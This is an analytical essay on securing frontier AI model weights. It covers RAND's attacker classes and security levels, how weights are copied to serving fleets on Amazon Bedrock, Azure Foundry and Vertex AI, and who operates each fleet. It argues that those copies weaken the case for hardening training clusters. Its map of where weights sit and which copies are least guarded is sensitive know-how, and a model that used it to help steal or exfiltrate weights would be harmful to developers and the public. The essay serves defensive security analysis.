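# Frontier model weights on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Google Vertex AI, and what securing a training cluster can still protect

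## What is being protected, and from whom?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models in large data centres, and afterwards they guard the model's weights, a very large file of numbers, most closely. Suppose a developer builds a data centre to train its next model and defends it well, with guards, few people allowed near the machines and almost no connection to the outside. When training ends, the developer copies the weights to cloud data centres on several continents so that paying customers can use the model. How much protection does the first data centre's security still give once the same file is stored in the others?

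### Weights, clusters and serving fleets

A language model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The final numbers are the weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described them as massive matrices stored mostly in specialised data centres, though researchers still sometimes kept copies on their laptops at the time. Much of the vocabulary used below comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes and considered this a help to defenders, because that much data is hard to move unnoticed.

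Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and it costs almost nothing compared with training. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent of computing for every thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at inference. Those models and prices are old, but the gap between the two costs is why weights are worth stealing, since a thief can run the model without paying to train it.

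Training and inference also suit different places. Training ties up a huge number of chips on a single task, so developers use a dedicated training cluster, which is a data centre or part of one built for a single developer. Inference is easier to split up, because a modest group of machines can hold one copy of the model, and a developer with more customers can add more groups in more places. The serving fleet is all the machines, across all locations, that hold the weights to answer customers. A training cluster can in principle do without most outside connections, but a serving fleet exists to answer strangers over a network. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, calls deployed models prime targets for this reason.

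Developers sell some of this inference directly and some of it through model marketplaces. A marketplace is a cloud company's service for using many developers' models through one account. The three that matter here are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry on the Azure platform, and Google's Vertex AI, and their owners are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. (Which company administers the machines behind each one varies.)

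A developer that puts the same model on all three platforms, as Anthropic does with Claude, does so mostly because customers are already there. A bank that keeps its records on Azure would rather call a model on Azure than send those records to a new supplier. Buying the model through Azure is also easier, because the bank already has a contract with Microsoft, has probably finished a security review, and may have promised a minimum yearly spend that the model can count towards. The hyperscalers also own a great many of the world's AI chips, so a developer that is short of chips has good reason to use their clouds.

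### Stolen weights and stolen access

Many people misuse AI models after stealing only a login. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model was accessible for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. The incident was serious, but nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out and fixed the flaw the same day.

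If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access. A thief who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model indefinitely on machines unknown to the developer. RAND named only two things such a thief still needs, which are computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Getting the computing power is a real obstacle for a hobbyist with a laptop, but not for a government.

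A thief who steals the weights can also escape the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are habits that the developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons, and Thiergart pointed out that whoever has the weights can remove that training. Others are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and these are not part of the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security write-up that summarises the company's own document, reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have exactly the same weights and differ only in the screening programs around them. Fable 5 is the version for general release, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to invited users because of its hacking ability. A thief who copied Fable 5 from a machine serving ordinary customers would therefore have Mythos 5.

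The developer also cannot see how a thief uses a stolen model, because the thief's private copy sends it no requests. According to the same write-up, Anthropic has caught several real attacks only by examining many requests together over time, since no single request looked harmful, and it is moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models for that purpose.

A leak of model weights cannot be reversed. Leaks have already happened: RAND pointed to press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and counted at least one of the two as a permanent leak of a model that was then among the strongest in existence. Control also ends when a developer publishes weights on purpose, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The question of protection therefore concerns only models whose weights are still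 secret, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

Distillation falls between the two kinds of theft. Someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, said in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were doing this to American frontier models. Distillation produces an imitation of the model without taking its weights. It also takes a lot of traffic, which the developer has some chance of spotting. Anthropic's definition of a successful attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. A secure training cluster does nothing to stop distillation, because the distiller uses ordinary access to the model. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive by comparison as it makes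 distillation and other misuse of access harder.

A training cluster holds other secrets besides weights, including the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines these. An engineer can memorize such an insight or give it away in a conversation at a conference, which nobody can do with terabytes of weights. However, a thief who gets the weights may learn some of the techniques from them.

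### RAND's attackers and security levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can likely stop OC3 operations and anything weaker. The study drew on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The sizes in the table are rough equivalents for comparing operations.

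| Class | Rough size of one operation | Example attacker | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money but real access | A criminal hacking syndicate | SL3: likely stops such syndicates, and insiders |
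| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4: likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, pursuing a top priority | SL5: could plausibly stop most such operations |

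The attackers' budget grows a millionfold from SL1 to SL5. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop their attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system does.

Under RAND's definitions, the most capable countries each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that such a country cares about most. Whether a model faces an OC4 or an OC5 operation therefore depends largely on how badly a government wants it. Thiergart thought that models able to automate AI research would be among the most valuable resources on earth, so an operation to steal one would be OC5.

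Insiders first appear at SL3. An insider is someone who misuses access that comes with their job, and RAND's example is a senior member of the developer's research team. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures differ. People disagree about whether a technician at a cloud company counts as a developer's insider.

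RAND's security levels apply to individual systems rather than whole companies. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the developer's internal use, a public service for customers, and a separate organisation running the model by itself. A developer could therefore reach SL4 for training but only SL2 where a separate organisation runs the model.

### Where the developers stand

In 2024 RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. A year later Nevo, the study's lead author, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state, and that the United States was still years from being able to do both. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, wants American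 developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It describes a target that current best practice at frontier developers does not yet meet, according to the group's own page, Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

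RAND's experts disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could do much to hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, hardening a cluster against OC5 is futile wherever the other copies of the weights are kept.

The best current estimate is that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it. This comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on outside security reviews, which other outlets retold. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who place both companies "at or just below" SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same estimate, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns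 Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that neither is fully at SL3.

Anthropic disputes this, saying that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, since an outsider may miss defences that the company keeps quiet about, though an outsider may also miss weaknesses. But Anthropic's own account nearly matches RAND's. Its August 2026 risk report describes protections aimed at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel attack methods. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, and a senior researcher is presumably a sophisticated one, so by RAND's definition Anthropic claims most but not quite all of SL3. Anthropic adds that no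 frontier developer can stop the attackers it excludes.

Earlier estimates are consistent with slow improvement in security. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with some much lower. An older company-by-company assessment, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim of SL2 credible. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, rated the frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. It credited Anthropic with a few SL4 measures, including a rule that machines run only approved programs. Anthropic also has an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a protected system, but it enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 calls for hardware enforcement.

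The gap between RAND's attacker classes may be smaller than it looks, because RAND sized them by people and money, and AI lets a few people do more. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) recounts. Breaking into a company's systems falls far short of stealing terabytes of weights, but the team was also much smaller than the ten people RAND had in mind for OC3. More broadly, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

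Each of these estimates gives a company one number, without rating its training cluster and serving fleet separately. Anthropic's risk report does distinguish between places in one respect. One reason it gives for expecting weight security to get harder is that new computing capacity keeps coming online across several providers, some with more mature security than others.

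## Where do the weights go, and who runs the machines?

Customers can buy access to Claude Fable 5 directly from Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock or through Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's staff run the model on some of the machines behind these services. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the model, and Anthropic's staff cannot reach the machines.

### From the training run to a customer's request

During training, software saves the weights to storage at intervals, in files called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. One checkpoint eventually becomes the product. Developers publish little about how they prepare it, so the steps described here are based on ordinary engineering practice. A checkpoint also contains extra numbers needed only for training, and it is laid out for thousands of chips working on one task. Engineers remove the extra numbers, often round the weights to fewer digits to save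 memory, and divide the file again to suit the chips that will serve customers.

Because clouds use different chips, a model that runs on several of them may need several such versions, any one of which would be enough for a thief. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* includes a statement from Nvidia that Claude runs on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google also design their own chips.

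The developer then sends the file, normally encrypted, to the cloud company's storage. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second link. In this step, the developer deliberately moves the weights outside the training cluster's protection. Even a cluster with strict limits on outgoing data needs an approved way to export a finished model, either over a network or on physical drives.

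Bedrock is the easiest of the three marketplaces to follow. A contributor to AWS re:Post, a question-and-answer site run by Amazon's cloud division AWS, quoted company documentation from around 2024 saying that each developer uploaded its models to its own "escrow account". Bedrock's inference account had permission to call those models, but the escrow accounts had no permission to reach Bedrock's accounts. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a write-up of a talk at an AWS security conference, describes a similar layout, in which the model sits in S3, AWS's file storage, in a different account from the one that receives customers' requests.

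Encrypted storage usually involves two keys. One key encrypts the model's weights, and a second key, which stays inside a guarded key service, encrypts the first. To load the model, the serving software sends the encrypted first key to the key service, which checks the software's permissions and sends back a usable key. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes an exchange like this for models that customers have adapted with their own data. AWS presumably treats developers' original models similarly. This encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not against a person or program that the key service trusts.

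To answer requests, the server must next copy the decrypted weights into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A customer sends a request to an endpoint, a web address for programs. The marketplace checks who the customer is and whether they may use the model, then passes the request to a group of chips that already has the weights in memory. The customer receives the answer but not the weights. Unless the chips have special protection against the machine's own administrators, the weights stay readable in memory for as long as the model is in service.

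The operator may later add chips in other regions (a region is a geographic area in which a cloud company runs one or more data centres). The developer's original model must then be copied to each new region, because the chips there have to hold the weights. AWS keeps a customer's adapted model in the region where the customer created it until someone copies it elsewhere (*Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*, 2026).

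Large customers can increase the number of copies of a model. In the 2024 design that AWS Community describes, most customers shared a pool of machines, but a very heavy user could reserve some for itself. The reserved machines loaded their own copy of the model, sometimes with the customer's adapted version.

### Bedrock's separate accounts

In Amazon's cloud, one account cannot access another's files or machines unless someone grants permission. In *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS describes a dedicated "model deployment account" for each developer, which the developer cannot access. This differs slightly from the escrow accounts, since developers must at least have been able to put files into those. AWS may have changed the design, or the files may pass from an upload account to a deployment account.

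Either way, the separation mainly protects customers from the developer. A bank can send confidential documents to Claude on Bedrock without Anthropic seeing them. Keeping each developer in its own account probably also makes it harder for a mistake with one company's model to expose another's. But the separation does not protect the weights from Amazon, because the AWS team that runs Bedrock owns the deployment accounts.

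*Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* applies the phrase "zero operator access" to Bedrock and explains that Anthropic personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure. This explanation rules out access only by Anthropic's own staff, and leaves open what staff at Amazon, which owns the machines, can do. Someone reading quickly could take the phrase to mean that nobody has access.

OpenAI uses the same phrase in its developer documentation, but about Amazon's staff. It says that AWS operators have no technical means of signing in to the computers that run Mantle, Bedrock's inference engine, or of reaching customers' data. This claim is more useful for weight security, since a technician who cannot sign in to a server will find it hard to copy anything from its memory. However, OpenAI does not mention the stored weights or the keys to them.

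OpenAI also says that if AWS detects an apparent image of child sexual abuse, AWS may move it out of the protected environment to store and review it. This exception is reasonable and concerns customers' data rather than weights, but it means that AWS software can move data out of machines that no AWS employee can sign in to. Anyone relying on the "no sign-in" promise to protect weights would therefore also want to know who can change that software.

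When a cloud provider runs the machines, the model's developer also gives up much of the monitoring. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS does not share requests or answers with OpenAI under either the default or the strictest data setting. AWS looks for abuse itself, and for some models it keeps suspicious traffic for up to 30 days. Customers who want Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock must also agree to review by AWS, so Anthropic presumably depends on AWS to notice attacks there that show up only across many requests.

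### Who operates each service

The operator is the company whose staff administer the machines a model runs on. The company that bills the customer is not always the operator. For example, AWS customers can buy Claude through two services with different operators, and both charges appear on the same AWS bill.

Amazon runs the whole inference stack for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, manages the usage limits and processes the customer's data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Bedrock has two interfaces for Claude, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. For several newer models, both connect to the same infrastructure, as Anthropic notes in *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*.

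OpenAI's models on Bedrock follow the same pattern, and OpenAI describes the infrastructure as managed by AWS. Until April 2026, only Microsoft could offer OpenAI's models through its own cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI revised its agreement with Microsoft that month, and Amazon began offering the models in a limited preview a day later. By 8 September, AWS had made GPT-6 Astra, which it then called OpenAI's most capable model to date, generally available (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

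According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft operates the inference for OpenAI's models on Azure and treats them as its own products. It sells GPT-6 Astra there through Microsoft Foundry. Claude is in the same marketplace, but Anthropic is both its seller and its operator. Customers can choose between two versions of Claude, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). One handles requests and runs the model entirely on Azure's machines, while the other uses Anthropic's infrastructure, which may be outside Azure. Anthropic is the operator in both, so a model hosted on Azure is not necessarily run by Microsoft.

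Anthropic also operates Claude Platform on AWS; AWS only checks customers' identities and bills them. When AWS (2026) announced the service in May, Anthropic processed customers' data outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic now uses AWS infrastructure, but it may still run the model elsewhere for workspaces created before 18 September 2026.

There is less public evidence about who runs the machines for Claude on Vertex AI, which Google now calls Agent Platform, but it suggests that Google does. Anthropic labels the service "Google managed" in the title of *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* and says there that Google decides when to retire each model, which is Anthropic's practice for services that a partner operates. Google Cloud also says its own serving layer directs requests for Claude to computing clusters in different regions.

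Google's Gemini models are the simplest case, because Google trains them, owns the cloud and runs the service. Amazon is in the same position with its Nova models on Bedrock. Neither has to give the weights to another company, which removes one handover and one set of outside staff. The weights still leave the training cluster, because Google has to load Gemini onto the machines that handle public requests.

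These categories simplify who controls the machines. When Anthropic runs Claude on machines rented from AWS or Azure, the cloud provider still owns the buildings and servers, and its technicians replace broken parts. The provider usually also controls the software that divides servers among customers. Anthropic's staff can administer the model, while the provider's staff have physical access to the chips that hold it. On Bedrock, the developer's staff have no access, and AWS has both administrative and physical access, except where its own design prevents it.

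Customers tend to push developers towards letting the cloud company operate the model, because their security departments want as few companies as possible near their data. Anthropic itself recommends Bedrock to organisations in regulated industries that need certain American government security approvals or need AWS to be the only company processing their data. One engineer quoted by InfoQ expected Anthropic's role as operator on Azure to cause trouble in large German companies, where OpenAI's models are much easier to get approved because Microsoft runs them. This preference is sensible for customers, but it gives developers a commercial reason to put their weights on machines they cannot inspect.

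### Regions, routing and the number of copies

The table shows where customers can call some of the strongest models. The figures for Bedrock come from AWS's model cards, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *GPT-6 Astra*, and its overview of the service. Bedrock also serves the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model and marketplace | Operator | Regions from which customers can call it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | 33 commercial regions, plus 2 for US government work |
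| GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | 17 |
| Grok 4.6 (from xAI) on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Every region that offers Bedrock |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Every commercial AWS region |
| Claude models in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | No count; global or US-only processing |
| GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No count; OpenAI models on Azure can have an EU zone |
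| Claude Fable 5 on Vertex AI | Google | No count; multi-region endpoints and a global one |
| Gemini models on Vertex AI | Google | No count; regional endpoints and a global one |

Customers can call Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock from 33 commercial AWS regions, but the chips that process a request may be on another continent, so a thief would not necessarily find the weights in all 33. Bedrock can keep a request in one region, route it among regions in one part of the world, or route it anywhere. AWS does not offer the single-region option for Fable 5.1 in any of the 33 regions. A company in Cape Town can call the model through the local region, but only with global routing, so the weights need not be in South Africa.

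AWS lists the destination regions for routing within North America, but its model card has no such list for global routing. A North American request that starts in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon goes to one of those three regions. One that starts in Northern California or either Canadian region can go to the same three or stay where it started. The North American option for Fable 5.1 therefore involves six regions at most.

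GPT-6 Astra has a similar pattern. Customers can call it from 17 regions, but they can keep a request within a single region only in Oregon, so Oregon must have a copy of the weights. The list of regions does not show whether any of the other 16 have one.

Pricing encourages customers to choose the routing option that reveals least about where the model runs. AWS charges $10 for a million input tokens of GPT-6 Astra with global routing, and $11 if the request has to stay in one region or one part of the world. Global routing also gives customers the most capacity when demand jumps, as AWS notes in *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing for OpenAI* (2026).

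On the other marketplaces, too, the address a customer uses may not show where the model runs. Google warns in its Cloud documentation that customers using its global endpoint, whether for Google's own models or its partners', cannot control or know which region will process a request. In Microsoft Foundry, a Claude deployment can have a Swedish address while the model runs somewhere else, possibly in the United States. On Claude Platform on AWS, a customer ties a workspace to one AWS region, but a request with the global setting can go to any data centre that Anthropic operates.

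Google sometimes discloses more about where the machines are. Google Cloud publishes one list of where customers can buy Claude Sonnet 5 and another of where Google processes requests for it. The first list has the United States, Europe and the global endpoint. The second adds Singapore, so Google presumably has the weights there even though it sells no Singapore endpoint for the model.

The regions where a model is active can also change within weeks. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, found Claude Fable 5 active in two Bedrock regions, Virginia and Stockholm, on 10 June 2026. Two days later, American export controls led to the model's suspension. When it came back on 1 July, Classmethod found it active in five regions: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

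Stockholm was no longer on the list, but Classmethod's test could not show whether AWS had erased the weights there or had only stopped offering the model. The difference hardly matters to a customer, but any weights left in storage are still worth stealing.

Developers can limit how widely their weights are distributed. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview by invitation only and in one Bedrock region, Northern Virginia, according to its *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*.

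None of these companies publishes the number of copies of the weights, and even a complete list of hosting regions would not reveal it. A region can contain several data centres, each with many groups of chips, and every group that can answer a request by itself has a full set of weights in memory. If ten chips can hold a model and its working data, 10,000 chips devoted to that model would hold 1,000 copies in memory, besides those in storage. The real figures could be much higher or lower, and they probably change by the hour as operators shift chips from one model to another.

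Copies of the weights in the same data centre mostly share the same guards, administrators and software, so each extra copy there adds little separate risk. The number of separately run fleets of machines may matter more. Anthropic says that Claude Platform on AWS uses a different pool of machines from both Bedrock and Anthropic's own direct service, which makes three fleets for Claude. The machines in Azure and Google's cloud presumably add two more. At least three companies (Anthropic, Amazon and Google) operate Claude across these five fleets. Microsoft owns machines that hold the weights but does not operate the model.

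## Do copies elsewhere make a secure cluster pointless?

Claude's weights are probably in five separately run fleets as well as the cluster where Anthropic trained them. Every copy would be equally useful to a thief, so a thief can look for the one that is easiest to steal. If that copy is in a fleet, the guards and network limits at the training cluster don't protect it.

### The argument from the least secure copy

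When RAND set out its security levels, it wrote that weights "can still be stolen" if less secure copies exist, however comprehensive a system's security is otherwise. This is because different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the same file. Spending heavily to stop hackers does not make it harder to bribe a technician, and every extra copy of the weights may add technicians who could be bribed.

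Stealing an extra copy of the weights is one of the 38 attack methods on RAND's list. The copy may be one the company made on purpose but guards badly, such as a backup, or one that everyone has forgotten, such as a checkpoint left on a disk after training. RAND's examples come from outside AI. Attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less secure part of its systems. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people on a laptop, which was stolen. Better security for the department's main database would not have protected the copy on the laptop.

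The hyperscalers that hold marketplace copies have large security teams. RAND noted that organisations with only basic security become much better protected by using a modern cloud provider, so a fleet serving the model could be safer than a carelessly run cluster. The argument that copies elsewhere make a secure cluster pointless works only if the cluster is better defended than at least one of these fleets. That is very likely true of a cluster built for SL4 or SL5, because a fleet has to accept requests from outside users and, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, often uses rented chips in shared and widely scattered data centres.

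Suppose a developer brings its cluster to SL5 while the fleets stay at SL3. An ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence agency (OC4) would probably fail at the cluster, but the fleets' SL3 defences could not reliably stop it. A model that is in both places therefore has only SL3 protection in practice, and the money spent raising the cluster from SL3 to SL5 has not made that model any safer.

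Researchers who study security spending have formal versions of this argument. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) treats a defence as only as strong as its weakest target, because an attacker can attack anywhere. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) describes a "weakest-link game", in which an attacker and a defender each divide their resources among several sites. The defender wins only by committing more than the attacker at every site. If there are six sites and the attacker could put all ten of its units into any one of them, the defender needs more than ten units at each site, or over sixty in total, to be certain of winning.

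One solution is not to make the extra copies. At SL2, RAND already wants developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on it. For models that governments want to monitor, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests going further by preventing the weights from leaving one data centre and watching that data centre closely. A developer that sells a model through three marketplaces can no longer keep that model's weights in one data centre.

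### A model with two targets

Simple arithmetic shows when the argument holds. The percentages here are illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That doesn't mean the risk is small, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

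In a given year, let p be the chance that someone steals the weights from the cluster, and q the chance that someone steals them from the serving fleet. The weights stay secret only if neither theft happens, so if the two are independent, the total chance of theft is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p at 10% and q at 20%, the total is 28%. If the developer improves the cluster's security until p is 1%, the total falls to 20.8%. Reducing p by nine percentage points therefore reduces the total by 7.2. In general, the total falls by (1 − q) times the reduction in p, because security at the cluster makes a difference only in years when nobody steals the weights from the fleet.

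Now suppose a single attacker compares both targets and attacks the easier one. The chance of theft is then max(p, q), the larger of the two numbers. It is 20% both before and after the improvement, so the developer has gained nothing.

| Assumption | Total risk with the cluster at 10% | Total risk with the cluster at 1% | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, fleet at 20% | 28% | 20.8% | 7.2 points |
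| Independent attempts, fleet at 90% | 91% | 90.1% | 0.9 points |
| One attacker who picks the easier target, fleet at 20% | 20% | 20% | None |
| An even chance of either kind of attack, fleet at 20% | 24% | 20.4% | 3.6 points |

Securing the cluster can also add almost no protection when attempts are independent, if the fleet is insecure enough. Even if the fleet's risk is only 20%, the cluster may not be the best place to spend. Halving the fleet's risk to 10% and leaving the cluster's at 10% lowers the total risk from 28% to 19%, a bigger reduction than the developer gets from making the cluster ten times safer.

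### Which attackers can switch targets?

Some people who could steal weights cannot choose which copy to attack. Anthropic's staff cannot reach the machines behind Bedrock, so a dishonest Anthropic researcher would have to steal Claude's weights from systems that Anthropic runs. Criminals who trick one employee into revealing a password can attack only the systems that the password gives access to.

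Accidental leaks happen without anyone choosing a target. RAND mentions that in 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of its own confidential data through an access token with overly broad permissions. Over 11% of the more than 20,000 American data breaches that government bodies have made public involved an organisation disclosing the information by mistake. *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (2012) accounts for accidents by giving each target a chance of failing at random as well as a chance of deliberate attack. A similar accident at a training cluster would add to the total risk however well or badly the fleet was defended.

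A government can switch targets most easily. An OC4 operation has the people and the time to study the cluster, decide that it is too hard and turn to a fleet. An even richer operation could attack both, but the formula for independent attempts would not really apply, because a team that lacks the skill to break into the fleet is unlikely to break into a better-defended cluster. If skill alone decides the outcome, the total chance of theft is again the chance of theft from the easier target.

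Protecting a cluster against insiders, criminals and mistakes takes it to roughly SL3, and that protection keeps much of its value even when the same weights are in several fleets. Going from SL3 to SL5 costs far more and is meant to stop governments, which are also the attackers best able to go after a fleet instead. For a model already on sale, the argument from the least secure copy is therefore most convincing against spending on SL5.

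### Many sites, one set of administrators

So far q has covered the whole fleet. If a fleet has thirty sites and each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one loses them is about 14%. Closing half the sites would cut that to about 7%.

But one cloud company's sites are unlikely to be independent, since one flaw in shared software or one corrupt administrator could expose them all. If each site's 0.5% risk came entirely from a flaw in the shared software, that flaw would expose all thirty sites or none, and the total risk would still be 0.5%.

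A shared system that gives access to thirty sites is also a more tempting target than one that gives access to a single site, so its risk of being breached is probably higher. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of getting in through the shared system and a separate 0.05% chance of getting in through each site. The total risk is about 6.4%. Closing half of the sites lowers it only to 5.7%, while halving the shared system's risk lowers it to 4%.

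FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), an American think tank's study of training data centres, describes this danger inside a single cluster. An intruder who gets into the "management plane", the systems that schedule work, update firmware and control machines remotely, may be able to spread through the whole cluster. Serving fleets need similar systems. If a developer rents its training cluster from a hyperscaler that also runs one of its serving fleets, it should ask whether the cluster and the fleet share any of these systems. If they do, an attacker might enter through the fleet and reach the cluster, so p would depend partly on q.

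### What a marketplace normally never receives

The cluster holds several things that a developer has no reason to send to a marketplace, although the two-target model assumes that the cluster and the fleet contain the same thing. For the things held only in the cluster, q is close to zero and the total risk is about p, so the developer keeps the full benefit of a more secure cluster.

This changes the best division of effort even against an attacker who can choose which site to attack. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) analyses a case with two sites and a fixed defence budget. If the budget allows, the defender does best by equalising the expected loss at the two sites, which is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage. If a break-in at the cluster would do ten times as much damage as one at the fleet, and the chance of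 a successful attack on the fleet is 20%, the chance at the cluster should be 2%. A developer can therefore have good reason to defend its cluster better than its fleets.

Unreleased models are the most obvious example of something worth more than the models on sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced a release to a limited group of partners on 7 April. During that time, staff were using a much stronger model than customers could buy. Anthropic described the model's abilities as substantially beyond those of any it had trained before. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

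A model that the developer withholds from general sale can still reach a marketplace. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview by invitation through Bedrock, and claudefa.st, an unofficial guide to Claude, also lists Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as ways to access it. Once the weights have left the developer's own systems, a thief could steal them from elsewhere, even if only a few customers can use the model.

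Other developers also use models before selling them, as Anthropic does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that this appears to have happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and adds that companies may never release some internal models. Outsiders also know less about unreleased models, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that this makes it especially hard to judge how much harm a thief could do with one.

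A cluster also stores checkpoints, which FAI calls "a portable copy of the model". Checkpoints from a run still in progress may be the only copies of the next model, while intermediate checkpoints from a finished run add little for someone who can steal the final version from a fleet. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that every stage of training deserves protection in principle, but that attackers' most likely immediate target is the weights from the last stage. This supports the argument from the least secure copy, because those are the weights a developer sends to marketplaces.

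Protecting model versions without safeguards is a weaker reason to secure a cluster than it may seem. Anthropic makes a "helpful only" version of its models for testing, with no safeguards, and has no reason to sell it. But a capable thief can remove the safeguards from the ordinary version, so keeping the helpful-only version secret only makes that thief do the extra work of removing them.

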